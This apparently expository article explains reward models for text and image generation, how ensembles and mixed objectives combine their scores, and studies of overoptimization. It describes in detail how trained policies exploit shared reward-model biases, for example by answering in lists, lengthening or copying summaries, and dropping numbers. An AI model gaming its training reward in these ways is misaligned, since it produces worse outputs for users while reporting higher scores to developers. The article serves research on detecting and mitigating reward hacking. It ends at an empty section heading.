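# Reward-model ensembles and mixed reward objectives: do higher scores mean better outputs?

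## How reward models score outputs and how their scores are combined

A reward model is trained to give an output, such as a summary, picture or piece of music, a numerical score meant to represent its quality. Developers use reward models to fine-tune generative models after their initial training. The generative model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This method became standard for language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have since applied it to image and music generation.

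Any single reward model makes mistakes, so developers often combine several in the hope that the mistakes cancel out. A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models of the same kind, such as five that differ only in the random seed used in training. A mixed reward objective combines reward models of different kinds or purposes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the image-generation system T2I-R1 among recent examples. T2I-R1 combines scores from a human-preference model, an object detector, a model that answers questions about the image, and a model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

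Training on a combined score usually raises that score, but the outputs may not get better. Quality here means how well people would judge an output to serve its purpose, such as whether a summary is useful to its reader, or whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for and is good to look at. No score measures this directly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time, so even human labels are a rough guide to quality. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises because the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and not because the output improves.

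### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an update changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy generates the outputs for the next round, while the reward model normally stays fixed.

Much of the trouble arises because the reward model learned from a fixed collection of outputs, produced by an earlier version of the policy or some other model, while the policy it scores keeps changing. It might score nearly everything in that collection sensibly but give a far too high score to one odd kind of output that appears once in ten thousand samples. A validation set would hardly show the fault, but each update strengthens whatever scores high, so the odd output may become common after enough rounds. *Helping or Herding?*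 (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "semi-adversarial dynamic", in which alignment shifts the distribution of the reward model's inputs and so makes errors more likely. Validation accuracy, the figure usually reported for a new reward model, describes its behavior on data like its training data, and the policy may come to produce quite different outputs.

### Contrastive and discriminative reward models

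A contrastive reward model scores an output by how close it lies to the prompt in a shared embedding space. One network maps texts to vectors in this space, and another maps images or sounds. The best-known example for images is OpenAI's CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced; CLAP is its counterpart for audio. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was also compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

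Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a score. If c is the embedding of the text and v that of the image,

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5 only to make scores fill the range from 0 to 1, since the observed cosines ran from about zero to about 0.4. It was designed to judge captions for existing images, but people who train image generators use it to check an image against its prompt. It uses no human preference data. A high score means roughly that the image and text look like a true pair from the web. The training objective favors a well-drawn hand over a badly drawn one only if the captions happen to distinguish them.

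A discriminative reward model learns from labels that separate better outputs from worse. The labels can be ratings or classes, but most often they are choices between two outputs to the same prompt, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and outputs y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

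Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73 percent probability of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the output that the annotator chose and y⁻ is the other. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x doesn't change it. This matters when several models are combined, because their scores for the same prompt can have different offsets.

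The two kinds of model differ in how they are trained, but they can use the same scoring formula. PickScore, introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), is a scaled inner product of a text embedding and an image embedding, as in CLIP. *Pick-a-Pic* fine-tunes the network on human choices, using a softmax over the scores of the two images. A softmax over two scores equals the sigmoid of their difference, so this is Bradley-Terry training applied to a contrastive model.

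Fine-tuning CLIP on users' choices changes what its score measures. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, the fine-tuned model, PickScore, predicted users' choices with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 60.8 percent for the original CLIP. Random guessing scored 56.8 percent (ties earn partial credit), and human annotators, who did not know what the user had in mind, scored 68.0 percent. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selected the more attractive image, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt.

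### Image scorers and the encoder they share

Six image scorers recur in the cases below: CLIPScore, PickScore, the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and its successor, HPSv3. Schuhmann built the LAION predictor, presented in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022), to filter a web-scale image collection. The last three come from *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

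| Scorer | Kind | Backbone | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Contrastive | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million web image-text pairs, no preference labels |
| LAION aesthetic predictor V2 | Discriminative (ratings) | Linear model on OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 image embeddings | Ratings from 1 to 10 of generated images, logos and photographs |
| ImageReward | Discriminative (pairs) | BLIP, another image-text model | 136,892 compared pairs, split by prompt into training and test sets |
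| PickScore | Discriminative (pairs) | CLIP-H | 583,747 choices by users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | Discriminative (pairs) | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 645,090 comparisons by paid annotators |
| HPSv3 | Discriminative (pairs) | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons |

"Preference" means something somewhat different in each of these datasets. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. Kirstain and colleagues recorded the choices of the people who wrote the prompts, who could choose for any reason. The aesthetic predictor takes only the image embedding as input, so its score cannot reflect whether the image is related to the prompt.

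HPSv2 reached 83.3 percent accuracy on its own test set, where two individual annotators agreed 78.1 percent of the time. That score may be inflated, because Wu and colleagues tuned the model's hyperparameters for accuracy on the same test set. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv2 reached 65.7 percent, about level with the 65.3 percent agreement between two people.

Four of the six scorers use a CLIP-type encoder. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from the same size of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. OpenCLIP has its own weights, but *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* notes that the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, a dataset widely used to train OpenCLIP models, were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. The scorers are also linked through the images that people compared. Schuhmann reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion V1, an open image generator, trained it on pictures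 that scored 5 or more on the aesthetic predictor. Stable Diffusion and its relatives supplied many of the images in the preference datasets. HPSv3 replaces the CLIP backbone, but Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose its real photographs, keeping the top 10 percent in each category.

A contrastive scorer and a discriminative one can appear independent but share an encoder. If that encoder maps an undistorted image and a distorted one to nearly the same vector, a linear model on top of it cannot separate them. Fine-tuning can fix this fault, but only where the preference labels expose it. An error that varies with the output and has the same direction in every reward model in the set is a shared bias, and averaging their scores does not remove it. A shared encoder makes such a bias more likely but does not prove that one exists.

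Another weakness of HPSv2 is the age of its dataset, which, according to Ma and colleagues, includes no images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. If a developer uses HPSv2 to train a newer generator, even the first images it scores, before optimization has changed the policy, will be unlike those in the dataset.

### Combining several scores

Given k reward models that score the same output, a developer can aggregate the scores r₁, …, rₖ in several ways:

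- a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, the natural choice for a mixed reward objective, where the weights express how much each purpose counts;
- the mean, which is the weighted sum with equal weights 1/k;
- the median, which ignores a single extreme score when k is at least three;
- the minimum, also known as worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus the standard deviation of the k scores, which lowers the reward when the models disagree (Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance instead);
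- the average rank, for which each model ranks the outputs to a prompt and the ranks, not the scores, go into the average.

Sums and means are difficult to use in practice because reward models score on different scales. The generators that Wu and colleagues tested have average HPSv2 scores between about 23 and 28, while those in Xu and colleagues' comparison have average ImageReward scores between −1.24 and 0.26. A scorer whose values vary more across outputs dominates a raw sum whatever the nominal weights, so some trainers normalize each reward separately first. Combining ranks instead of scores avoids this problem but discards the margins, so an output that wins narrowly gets the same rank as one that wins by a lot.

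The constant C(x) causes a problem specific to the minimum and the median because it can differ between models. Two Bradley-Terry models can fit the data equally well even if one scores every answer to a given prompt three points higher than the other. The minimum then always comes from the lower-scoring model, although the gap doesn't reflect answer quality. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

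Averaging the models' scores reduces errors that are independent across models, but Coste and colleagues note that one model's large overestimate can still raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit it. Taking the minimum is more conservative and avoids this problem as long as at least one model does not overestimate. In their experiments with five language reward models and 25 percent of the training labels flipped, selecting outputs by the mean eventually made them worse, while selecting by the minimum or the variance-penalized mean did not. These two methods protect better than the mean only where the models disagree, so the minimum is as wrong as the mean when all the models make the same error.

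### Four ways of optimizing against a score

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n outputs for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This involves no training, but the selected outputs still follow a different distribution from the policy's own. Researchers measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

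Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy in small steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) defines an objective that clips the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, so that pushing the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 doesn't improve the objective. In RLHF, developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward.

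Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the scores of a group of outputs to the same prompt take its place. Each output i receives a group-relative advantage, which *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) writes as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where G is the size of the group. Since an output counts only relative to its peers, developers often draw far more samples per prompt than with PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Subtracting the mean removes the constant C(x). Dividing by the standard deviation has a less welcome effect. Four outputs with scores 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 get the same advantages, from −1.34 to 1.34, as four with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the outputs are equally good and the scores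 differ only through a slight bias in the reward model, the policy still receives a full-strength push in the direction of that bias.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to pairs of preferred and dispreferred outputs with a simple cross-entropy loss, without reinforcement learning (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). The loss raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, with both probabilities measured against a reference model. Reward models can be used to choose the pairs. In *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), for example, Shen, Yuan and colleagues generate 16 candidate images per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, so any bias in the scorer passes into the training data.

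### The overoptimization curve

Researchers had seen policies get worse while their reward rose, but human labels cost too much for anyone to map the effect in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

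The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero, the level of the starting policy, at d = α/β. Because d is a square root, that means four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

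A KL penalty did not help much in this setting. It acted like early stopping, in that the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on hyperparameters. In a similar setup, Coste and colleagues found a small penalty useful with a conservative ensemble, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

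A later study asks how far the policy should move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from a gold reward that is "never observed" and prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the expected gain cannot exceed

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here s is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly, and squaring the number of comparisons multiplies it by only about 1.4. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the square-root-logarithmic form fitted with an R² between 97 and 99 percent.

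The gold score in both studies is the output of a held-out reward model. A held-out scorer is a reward model or judge that evaluates the policy but is not used to train it. For images, it is often a vision-language judge, a general model that takes an image and text as input and rates the image or answers questions about it. A held-out scorer can have its own biases, including the ones the policy has learned to exploit.

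Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of error could cause the downturn. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold reward on average by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the apparent gain, or half of it if the variances are equal. Such noise can't make the average gold reward fall. The measured gold score did fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or the proxy's errors depended on the outputs in a way that could lead optimization toward outputs the proxy overrated.

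## Google's ensembles of text reward models that differ only in random seed

An ensemble can correct an error only if some of its members don't make it, so its value depends on how the members come to differ. The least compute-intensive way to build one is to fine-tune the same pretrained language model several times with different random seeds. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave an early reason to doubt that this is enough. They copied a 417-million-parameter language model, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and fine-tuned each on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries. They hoped that disagreement among the copies would show which comparisons were worth sending to human labelers, but choosing by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random.

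To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from an oracle model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 percent of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several language models instead. The result matters for reward hacking because lowering the reward when members disagree helps only if disagreement is a sign of error.

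### Twenty-five reward models per task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research pretrained T5, an open Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (base, with 220 million parameters; large, with 770 million; and XL, with 3 billion). The seed determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. Because pretraining stopped before a full pass through the corpus, each model saw different text from the same source. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

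Google built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. In a pretrain ensemble, each model comes from a different pretraining run. In a fine-tune ensemble, the models share one pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. All the models in an ensemble have the same architecture and learn from the same labels.

The three tasks were:

- TL;DR, in which the policy summarizes posts from the forum Reddit and the reward models learn from human comparisons of summaries;
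- Helpfulness, in which the policy writes the next turn of a digital assistant in a conversation, again with human comparisons;
- XSum/NLI, in which the policy summarizes news articles and the reward is a classifier's estimate of whether the article supports the summary.

The policy was a T5-large model for the summaries and a small version of Google's PaLM-2 for the conversations. Eisenstein and colleagues optimized it with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness, and with PPO. For PPO, they trained a separate policy for each of several strengths of the KL penalty, each roughly to convergence.

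Before combining the scores, they had to remove the arbitrary constant C(x) from each reward model. With the small term they added for this purpose, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η = 0.01.

Adding a constant C to both rewards leaves the first term unchanged but adds 2C to the sum in the second. The second term is smallest when the two rewards sum to zero, so it pushes a model that scores a pair 5 and 3 toward 1 and −1, which predict the same preference. The XSum/NLI classifiers didn't need the second term because they learned from labels on single examples, which leave no constant undetermined.

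Two models judged the results, so the win rates below are not human ratings. The first was a reward model built on T5-XXL, a larger T5 than those in the ensembles, and trained on the same preference data. It was more accurate than any ensemble member, with 79.5 percent on TL;DR against an average of 71.4 percent for the XL models. Because it could have learned the same errors from the same labels, Eisenstein and colleagues also prompted PaLM-2-Large, which had not been trained on those labels, to choose the better of two responses. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers per order and took the majority.

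### Equal accuracy and different choices

The 25 reward models for each task performed almost equally well on validation data. On the two preference tasks, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points. But optimizing outputs against one of the models made their scores diverge.

For TL;DR at the XL size, a randomly drawn summary had an average reward of 0.67. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks 2.63, and reward models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. The gain over a random summary was therefore 89 percent of the first model's figure when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 76 percent when measured by models with different pretraining. At the base size the percentages were 94 and 80, so the shortfall was no smaller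 with larger models.

The difference between 89 and 76 percent roughly measures the error that reward models inherit from their pretraining run. A developer who checks a policy with a second reward model fine-tuned from the same base model would miss this error. The 76 percent may still be too high, since all 25 models learned from the same labels.

The reward models also chose different outputs. When selecting the best of 16 summaries, two XL models from the same pretraining run chose the same one 57 percent of the time, and two from different runs did so 40 percent of the time. Random choices would match about 6 percent of the time. As PPO training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

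### What the ensembles gained

Combining the members' scores should help if they disagree about the outputs that one of them overrates, and it did help. The table gives the share of prompts for which the T5-XXL evaluator scored the selected output above one from the starting policy. Each ensemble averages its members' scores.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
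|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base, n = 64 | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, large, n = 64 | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, XL, n = 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, base, n = 32 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, large, n = 32 | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, XL, n = 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble does best in every row. On TL;DR, its lead over the fine-tune ensemble is at least about as large as the fine-tune ensemble's lead over a single model. Five large models from separate pretraining runs, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, did about as well on TL;DR as one XL model with 3 billion, and five base models did much worse than one large model. So an ensemble is not obviously the better choice for a developer with a fixed budget.

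The aggregation method made little difference. With the XL pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the mean reached 90.0 percent, the mean minus the standard deviation 89.5, the median 88.9 and the minimum 88.3. The more cautious rules had a slight advantage only with smaller models on TL;DR.

PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and here the evaluator's scores began to fall. The clearest case is Helpfulness with base-size reward models. These are the average T5-XXL rewards of policies trained with progressively weaker KL penalties:

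| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble (mean) | Pretrain ensemble (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the single reward model, the fine-tune ensemble and the pretrain ensemble give almost the same results. With the weakest penalty, the policy trained on the single model produces outputs that the evaluator scores far lower, and the fine-tune ensemble does nearly as badly. The pretrain ensemble does much better, but its score has also fallen from its peak. With larger reward models, the pretrain ensembles showed no such decline on this evaluator.

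The results were less favorable when PaLM-2 was the evaluator. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles still beat single models, and pretrain ensembles still beat fine-tune ensembles on TL;DR, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on Helpfulness. For policies trained with PPO, PaLM-2's ratings showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate performance. The 90 percent in the table comes from such an evaluator, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the figure itself.

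On XSum/NLI the ensembles gained little, and the type of ensemble hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because very short summaries are an easy way to get a high reward from every reward model.

### Errors that all five members shared

The win rates don't show what the policies had learned to write. Eisenstein and colleagues read the outputs, picked out five changes and tracked them during PPO training, both for the pretrain ensemble with T5-large members and for each member used alone.

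On Helpfulness, the policy began to answer in lists. About 8 percent of the responses in the preference data are formatted as lists, and the share is roughly the same among preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The share was also about half when the policy was trained against any one of three of the five members alone.

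On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest run of characters they shared with the original post, a measure of copying. Annotators had favored slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but the trained policy took both far beyond anything in the preference data.

On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and omitted numbers. A summary that leaves out a defendant's age or the date of a trial can't get either wrong, so a reward for factual consistency alone favors leaving them out. The classifiers may be scoring correctly here. The problem would then be that the reward covers only one part of what makes a good summary, which adding more reward models of the same kind would not fix.

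These statistics don't directly measure quality, since a list can be the best answer to a question and a longer summary can be more useful. But annotators chose the list format no more often than they rejected it, so there is no obvious reason for half of all answers to use it. PaLM-2's win rates also fell on the same tasks, which suggests that the policies were not simply learning what people like.

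To explain why the members agreed about these outputs when they disagreed about so many others, Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work on ensembles in general, which found that they estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Near the boundary, two outputs are about equally good, so small differences between models change which one scores higher. Far from the training data, each model extends the trend it found in the data. For example, if the preferred summaries were a little longer than the others, all five models may learn that longer is better, and nothing in the data shows at what length that stops being true. PPO then moves the policy to a region where all the members "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner". Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help there because the standard deviation is small.

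This account fits length and copying well, since the policy amplified a weak trend in the preference data. It fits lists less well because the data has no such trend. The reward models might have learned to reward something that often accompanies lists, such as orderly structure or a confident tone, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Why a synthetic experiment gave a better result

Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion the same year. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, and their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better response in pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and in some experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of these labels. They used fine-tune ensembles, whose five members started from the same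 pretrained model, learned from the same data, and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the reward head.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, using an ensemble raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75 percent when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance-penalized mean prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but with PPO they only reduced it unless Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

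Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when the reward included the variance penalty. This is good evidence that the policy trained on the mean was finding outputs that some members overrated and others didn't, and that the penalty prevented this.

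The two studies agree that ensembles beat single reward models. They differ on whether problems remain, probably mainly because of the labels. Randomly flipped labels follow no pattern, so which ones a network memorizes, and how this affects its scores elsewhere, can vary with the seed. The resulting errors make ensemble members disagree, which the minimum and the variance penalty are designed to catch. Human labels also contain consistent tendencies, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, which every member learns.

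An experiment scored by a gold model can't detect this second kind of error. Suppose the gold model scores long answers too highly. The proxies learn to do the same, the policy writes longer answers, and both scores go up. This counts as an improvement because the gold score is the definition of quality. The experiment can therefore show how well an ensemble recovers the gold model's preferences, but not whether those preferences are any good. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and an evaluator that was not trained on them, so they had a chance of detecting the problem.

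Two smaller differences support the same conclusion. Coste and colleagues measured the trade-off between reward and KL divergence over the course of a training run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence. They note that a policy measured partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at that KL divergence, so it may not yet have found the worst exploits either. Coste and colleagues also used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters in most of their experiments. Small models may vary more from seed to seed, which would fit the slight advantage that cautious aggregation had with the smaller T5 models on TL;DR.

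### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring an output with an ensemble of five reward models means running five networks. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one of them.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that doesn't work, because the same feature can be in different places in each. Averaging works for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because their weights stay close enough that points on the line between them are also good models. WARM therefore can't use the separate pretraining runs that helped most in the T5 experiments. To make its reward models diverse, it instead varies the order of the training data, the starting checkpoint and, slightly, hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Ramé and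 colleagues take the starting checkpoints from a single run of supervised fine-tuning, a procedure they call Baklava.

Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging weights might work better than averaging scores. In a simplified two-layer model, let pⱼ be the probability that a training run learns to use feature j. As the number of reward models grows, the average of their scores gives the feature a weight proportional to pⱼ, while the averaged network gives it a weight proportional to pⱼ². A feature learned in one run out of ten therefore keeps a tenth of its full weight in the ensemble but only a hundredth in the averaged network. Such rarely learned features include the accidental details a network uses to memorize a wrong label. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the training labels, the averaged network memorized fewer of the flipped labels than the ensemble did and was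 more accurate on summaries from new policies.

Weight averaging does not weaken a feature that every run learns, because such a feature has pⱼ = 1 in the same formula, and 1 squared is still 1. If every reward model favors long summaries, the averaged model keeps that preference in full, and the preference becomes stronger relative to features that only some runs learned. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using summary length as their example.

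A TL;DR policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. Two details of the setup weaken this result. The judge was a prompted PaLM-L model that had also supplied the preference labels for training, so its biases counted as quality, much as with a gold model. The ordinary ensembles used as a baseline had only two members because of the computing resources they need, although an average of two models also did better than an ensemble of two. Reward hacking still occurred. Scores from a larger control reward model rose at first and then fell, and averaging more models delayed the fall. Going from six models to ten delayed it further but did not raise the peak.

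### Cheaper ensembles with fewer differences

Later methods also reduced the computation needed for training, usually by having ensemble members share more parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained model and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each layer. These matrices, called an adapter, often have less than 1 percent as many parameters as the original model. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained several adapters on one frozen model and lowered the reward by a multiple of the standard deviation of the adapters' scores. They found that adapters that differed only in their random initialization gave poor estimates of uncertainty, apparently because they were too similar.

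To make the adapters differ, Zhai and colleagues stack matrices from all of them into one and add a loss term that favors a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the overall size of the entries. This ratio is larger when the adapters use different directions in parameter space. They report that the resulting uncertainty penalty reduced overoptimization. However, two adapters can use different directions and still both give long answers a high score. The extra term makes the ensemble members differ, but not necessarily on the outputs that the frozen model represents badly.

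An ensemble can use even less compute by keeping the whole language model frozen and training only several small networks, or heads, that turn its final embedding into a reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses such an ensemble to decide which responses to send for labeling, with the mean of the heads' outputs as the reward estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. As with image scorers that share an encoder, the heads cannot recover a difference that the embedding leaves out, however much they vary.

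*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares the accuracy and calibration of several of these designs. Model size and initialization mattered most, and starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling worked better than starting from a general pretrained one. That choice is sensible for accuracy, but it may make reward hacking easier because the ensemble members then also share any errors from the earlier reward training. The paper evaluates the uncertainty estimates but doesn't test what happens when a policy optimizes against them.

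*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several "experts" inside a single reward model and then merges them. It copies the feed-forward layers of one fine-tuned language model into eight experts. One expert is always active, with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. The experts start out identical, and all their differences come from this routing, which leads the seven to specialize during training on preference data. After training, a weighted average merges all eight into one ordinary network, with the weights for the seven routed experts tuned on 1,000 preference pairs.

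On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model took no longer to score a batch than a single reward model, while an ensemble of four took four times as long. The merged model trained in about two hours, and the ensemble in four. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 nano, a policy trained with the best version of the merged model won 36.4 percent against one trained with a single ordinary reward model, lost 21.3 percent and tied the rest. It beat a policy trained with the mean of the four-model ensemble by a small margin, 22.0 to 17.6 percent. A version that used fewer experts during training lost to the ensemble by 17.1 to 11.8 percent.

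For several reasons, the reward curves that Fu and Xue report are weak evidence. Their gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, and the same overlap seemed to make T5-XXL's scores too generous. Even on that measure, the gold score with the merged model fell after its peak. The baseline was also weak, since the single reward model agreed with human preferences on only 44.6 percent of helpfulness comparisons, which is below chance.

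The table sets out what varies in each design and what stays the same.

| Design | What differs between members | What they share | Networks run per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Initial weights and sample of pretraining text | Architecture, text source, preference labels | Five |
| Fine-tune ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | Reward head's initial weights, data order | Pretrained model, preference labels | Five |
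| Weight averaging (Ramé and colleagues) | Data order, hyperparameters, fine-tuning checkpoint | Pretrained model, preference labels | One |
| LoRA ensemble (Zhai and colleagues) | Small adapters, pushed apart in training | Frozen pretrained model, preference labels | One, with several adapters |
| Reward heads (*ActiveUltraFeedback*) | Small networks on top of the final embedding | Frozen model and its embedding | One, with several heads |
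| Merged experts (Fu and Xue) | Tokens that the router sends to each expert | Fine-tuned model, preference labels | One |

Only the pretrain ensemble has members that differ in pretraining, and in every design the members share the same source of preference labels. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased average reward. The error that remains in a finite ensemble depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes using the covariance of those errors.

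An ensemble can also combine models from different developers, which differ in pretraining data as well as in seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematical problems and had four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, evaluate its solutions. The reward was the average log-probability of their answering "Yes". This reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. GSM8K has known answers, so a biased judge can't explain the fall. One of the four evaluators was the Qwen model in training, which made the ensemble less independent.

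## Biases that public language reward models have in common

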